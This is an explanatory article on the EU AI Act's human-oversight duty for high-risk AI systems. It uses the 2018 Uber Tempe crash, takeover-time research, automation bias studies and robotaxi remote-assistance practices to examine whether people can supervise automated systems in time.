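From December 2027, European law will require many safety-critical AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a person can oversee a system effectively depends largely on how much time they have. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the employee whose job was to supervise it looked up about one second before the impact.

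### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its most detailed duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* tells providers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
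- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

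Articles 13 and 15 support this duty. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy, limitations and oversight measures. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and backup systems can be part of meeting that requirement. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. An unreadable network could satisfy Article 13 if its instructions explain well enough how to use it.

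Article 14 has a similar gap. Providers must enable supervision, but the article doesn't specify how quickly a supervisor must be able to react or require a test in which supervisors catch real faults. The stop button also suits some machines better than others. Traffic signals can switch to flashing red, but a car that stops in a freeway lane is not in a safe state.

### Which machines the duty covers

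| Setting | Route into the Act | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-traffic management | Annex III, critical infrastructure | Yes, to safety components | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robots | Annex I, section A, through medical-device law | Yes, if the device needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Annex I, section B, through their own regulations | No | No date |

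The first two dates are new. The original Act set them at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards may give auditors a way to check whether a system is "effectively overseen".

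It is unclear whether a learned traffic-signal policy counts as a safety component. The Act's recitals describe the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. That description fits the conflict monitor, which contains no AI, better than the policy that chooses the next green light. A city could argue that its policy only manages traffic flow. The counterargument is that a policy also creates danger if it sends cars into a blocked junction or never gives pedestrians a turn to cross.

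For cars and aircraft, the Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. Robotaxi manufacturers therefore have no direct duty under Article 14, and the UN rules on automated driving matter more to them.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

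| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes to an unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes to a vehicle, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
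| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to a bicycle, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to an unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to a bicycle in the SUV's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins | Looking down |
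| 1.0 | Delay continues | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; the alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and tracked her as a new object. One position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to predict a path, the software predicted that she would follow her lane like a vehicle or bicycle. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

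They had also introduced the one-second delay, which they called "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second the software did not brake or warn the operator while it checked for a false alarm. If the car could still avoid the collision within the braking limits afterwards, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

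When the one-second delay began, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police measured average braking of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop the car in about 21 metres. If we ignore the time brakes take to build up force, immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the SUV just before it hit the woman. Braking at 7 m/s² from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

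The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### What the safety board blamed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking.

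The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they found that 18 operators had broken the phone policy in less than a year. The board also listed as contributing factors Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

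The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and received an award for her performance. A deployer could have cited this as evidence of competent supervision.

### The time a supervisor needs

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_harm

where t_harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the harm itself, and t_act includes the time the machine takes to respond. For a car, that means the braking distance counts too.

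Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stationary lorry becomes visible 150 metres ahead, and the software doesn't react. The car would reach the lorry in five seconds, but it needs 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so the driver has 3.1 seconds to start braking.

| Time until the driver brakes | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Stops 49 m before the lorry |
| 2.7 s | Stops 13 m before it |
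| 4 s | Hits it at 74 km/h |
| More than 5 s | Hits it at 108 km/h |

A steering fault can leave much less time. If the car is one metre from a barrier and suddenly veers three degrees towards it, the car hits the barrier in 0.64 seconds, before even an attentive driver could respond.

In a traffic control room, the available time varies far more. Suppose a badly chosen signal plan makes the queue on a 350-metre exit road grow by ten cars a minute. At seven metres per car, the queue takes five minutes to reach the junction behind it. An operator who needs a minute to notice the problem, another to understand it and 30 seconds to change the plan would finish with two and a half minutes left.

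An operator may take much longer than a minute to notice a problem at a junction. One who checks 200 junctions in turn, for five seconds each, returns to any one of them after about 17 minutes. An alarm that detects long queues would help this operator more than a faster way to override the signals. But if two crossing streams both get a green light, cars can collide within seconds, too soon for an operator to intervene, so the conflict monitor handles that case automatically.

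### How long people take to resume control

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues published the largest review of takeover times, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and after an earlier takeover in the same experiment.

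In the example above, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds stops in time, but one who is half a second slower than average doesn't. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how much takeover times vary in a simulator, where 26 drivers took control at motorway speed without any urgency. Some needed about two seconds and others more than 25. These times would be too pessimistic for the lorry, because people hurry in an emergency.

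Most of these experiments measure the time from a request to the driver's first action, but a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. Many software failures also come without a request, because the software has not detected its own mistake. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Attention declines during long periods of watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s with a task modelled on radar watching, in which people missed more signals after the first half hour. Eric Greenlee and colleagues (2018) found that participants watching for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive missed more of them and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

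A reliable system is harder to supervise. In a flight-simulation experiment that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, people caught about 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about 33% when it stayed constant. The supervisor of a good learned policy gets even less practice at catching failures than the people in that experiment did. If the policy makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 hours, a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year will encounter one every five years on average.

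Automation bias can mislead people even when they are paying attention. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled several studies of medical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect when 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of images when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real system gives it.

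Under Article 14, supervisors should stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions don't prevent it, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Explanations are an uncertain remedy too, since in some experiments they made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Supervised driving and driver monitoring

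Millions of drivers now supervise partial automation in their own cars. In 2024, NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in more than half of the 109 crashes it could examine in detail. An attentive driver could have reacted to many of those hazards. These cases all ended in a crash, so they don't show how often supervision succeeds.

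In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into Tesla, this time over its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The agency planned to examine whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. How to count the system's crashes is also disputed. In a 2026 letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked NHTSA about Tesla's use of a five-second window in its safety statistics, when the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Under the shorter window, a crash doesn't count if the driver switched the system off six seconds earlier, even if the driver was trying to recover from the system's mistake.

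Driver monitoring is meant to keep supervisors attentive. Some cars detect pressure on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. EU rules have required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the warning must go off when the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds.

In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. Full braking had to begin at least 1.2 seconds before impact, so the operator would have had around 1.3 seconds to look up, understand and brake, which is barely enough for someone who is already alert. A monitor that also reported to Uber's managers would have helped more, because it could have flagged the 26.5-second glance 23 minutes before the crash, in time for them to end the trip.

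Evidence from ordinary drivers is mixed. In a 2024 study, IIHS gave 14 people a Tesla with Autopilot for a month, during which they received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Warnings escalated 64% less often in the last week than in the first, because the drivers had learned to respond sooner. But they had partly adapted to the monitoring system instead of to the road. As the month went on, they looked away and took their hands off the wheel more around the time of the warnings.

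Cameras can't detect whether a driver understands the danger. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it even though they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to act. Monitoring reduces the time drivers take to notice a hazard (t_notice), but these drivers failed at the stage of understanding it (t_understand).

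### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars have no supervisor on board, but their companies employ people who can help remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends them a question, a person answers, and the software then uses or rejects the answer. In February 2026 about 70 people were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

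The powers of remote staff differ between companies. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can give a driverless lorry information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Motional's staff can approve the car's plan or suggest another path, according to a letter that the Senate office published with Interiano's. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

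The information about Tesla comes from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which collected answers from seven companies. None of them disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Motional reported that the share of its requests for remote help caused by unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to 6%. That suggests the software has improved at passing obstacles, but without the total number of requests, nobody can tell how much less help the cars need.

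Several companies reported their network delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility's is usually 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. A car at 15 m/s travels less than four metres in 250 milliseconds. When a stopped car requests help, this delay hardly matters compared with the time a person takes to pick up the request, study the scene and answer. The senator also asked for this response time, but Aurora and May Mobility didn't give it in their published replies.

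Staff who wait for the car to request help don't have to stare at an uneventful screen, which avoids the vigilance problem. But they can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't detect. For example, if the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, nothing triggers a request.

A person can also make a safe situation dangerous. In Austin in January 2026, a remote agent's wrong answer led a stopped car to drive past a school bus. The companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. It may be able to do so when the advice is to drive into an object that the sensors detect clearly, but a car that requests help because it can't classify the signals has no independent way to check the answer.

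The senator's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American driving licence. Waymo requires only a local licence from its staff in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. The NTSB places this agent in Novi, Michigan, so an overseas licence is an unlikely explanation. A safer procedure might require two people to agree before a car moves on from a stopped school bus. Article 14 similarly requires, in general, that two people confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

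### When every car asks at once

Most requests are harmless if the car can wait safely. Aurora says its lorries will pull off the freeway if nobody answers, and Motional's cars stop in a safe position. In Tempe, by contrast, the car kept going unless a person acted.

Waiting for confirmation became dangerous when a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

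Such a backlog can form when many cars request help at once. If 70 people each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. That could be plenty on an ordinary day, when requests arrive at random from different cities. If 700 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes. Companies size their staff for independent requests, but a power cut affects every car in the city at the same time. Stanford CIS adds that robotaxis blocked one another, so someone may have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

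Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. The most useful figures for a regulator would be how often the cars request help, how long they wait in the worst 1% of cases, and how often the answers are wrong. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, quoted in Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026), thinks openness about such limits would also help the companies, because people accept a technology more readily when they understand where it fails.

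### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice. He concluded that requiring oversight legitimises flawed systems. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, assign a person to oversee it and present the arrangement as safe, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

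Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* similarly criticizes Article 14 for relying on supervision without evidence that it reduces risk.

Green wrote about decisions such as bail and welfare, but much of his argument also applies to the Tempe crash. Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame as the front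 of a car absorbs an impact. The operator was streaming television, though, so she was partly at fault.

Defenders of oversight reply that Green's evidence comes largely from people whose roles made effective supervision impossible. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can be effective if the supervisor has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. Baum and Laux similarly say that supervisors need information, ability and authority. Someone supervising a moving machine also needs enough time to intervene.

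A study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports this reply. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that a technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. The call workers, who decided which reports to investigate, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, time to consider it and the authority to disagree.

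The reply shows that oversight can work, but only under conditions that some supervisors can't meet. A control-room operator with a five-minute queue and a useful alarm can meet them, but a driver who has 0.64 seconds to correct the steering can't, whatever training the deployer provides. Naming that driver as the safeguard hides the need for another one, such as automatic braking or a safety filter. Surgeons watching a robot can face both situations in one operation, with time to correct a badly placed clip applier but perhaps not to stop scissors that are already closing.

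A regulator can measure whether a particular supervisor meets the conditions. Airport security already tests its screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, which also gives them more to find. The provider of a traffic or driving system could plant faults in a realistic simulator and count how many its supervisors catch in time. If they caught all of 100 independent faults, the formula for a clean record would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 3%. People who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual, so the faults should come without warning and late in a shift.
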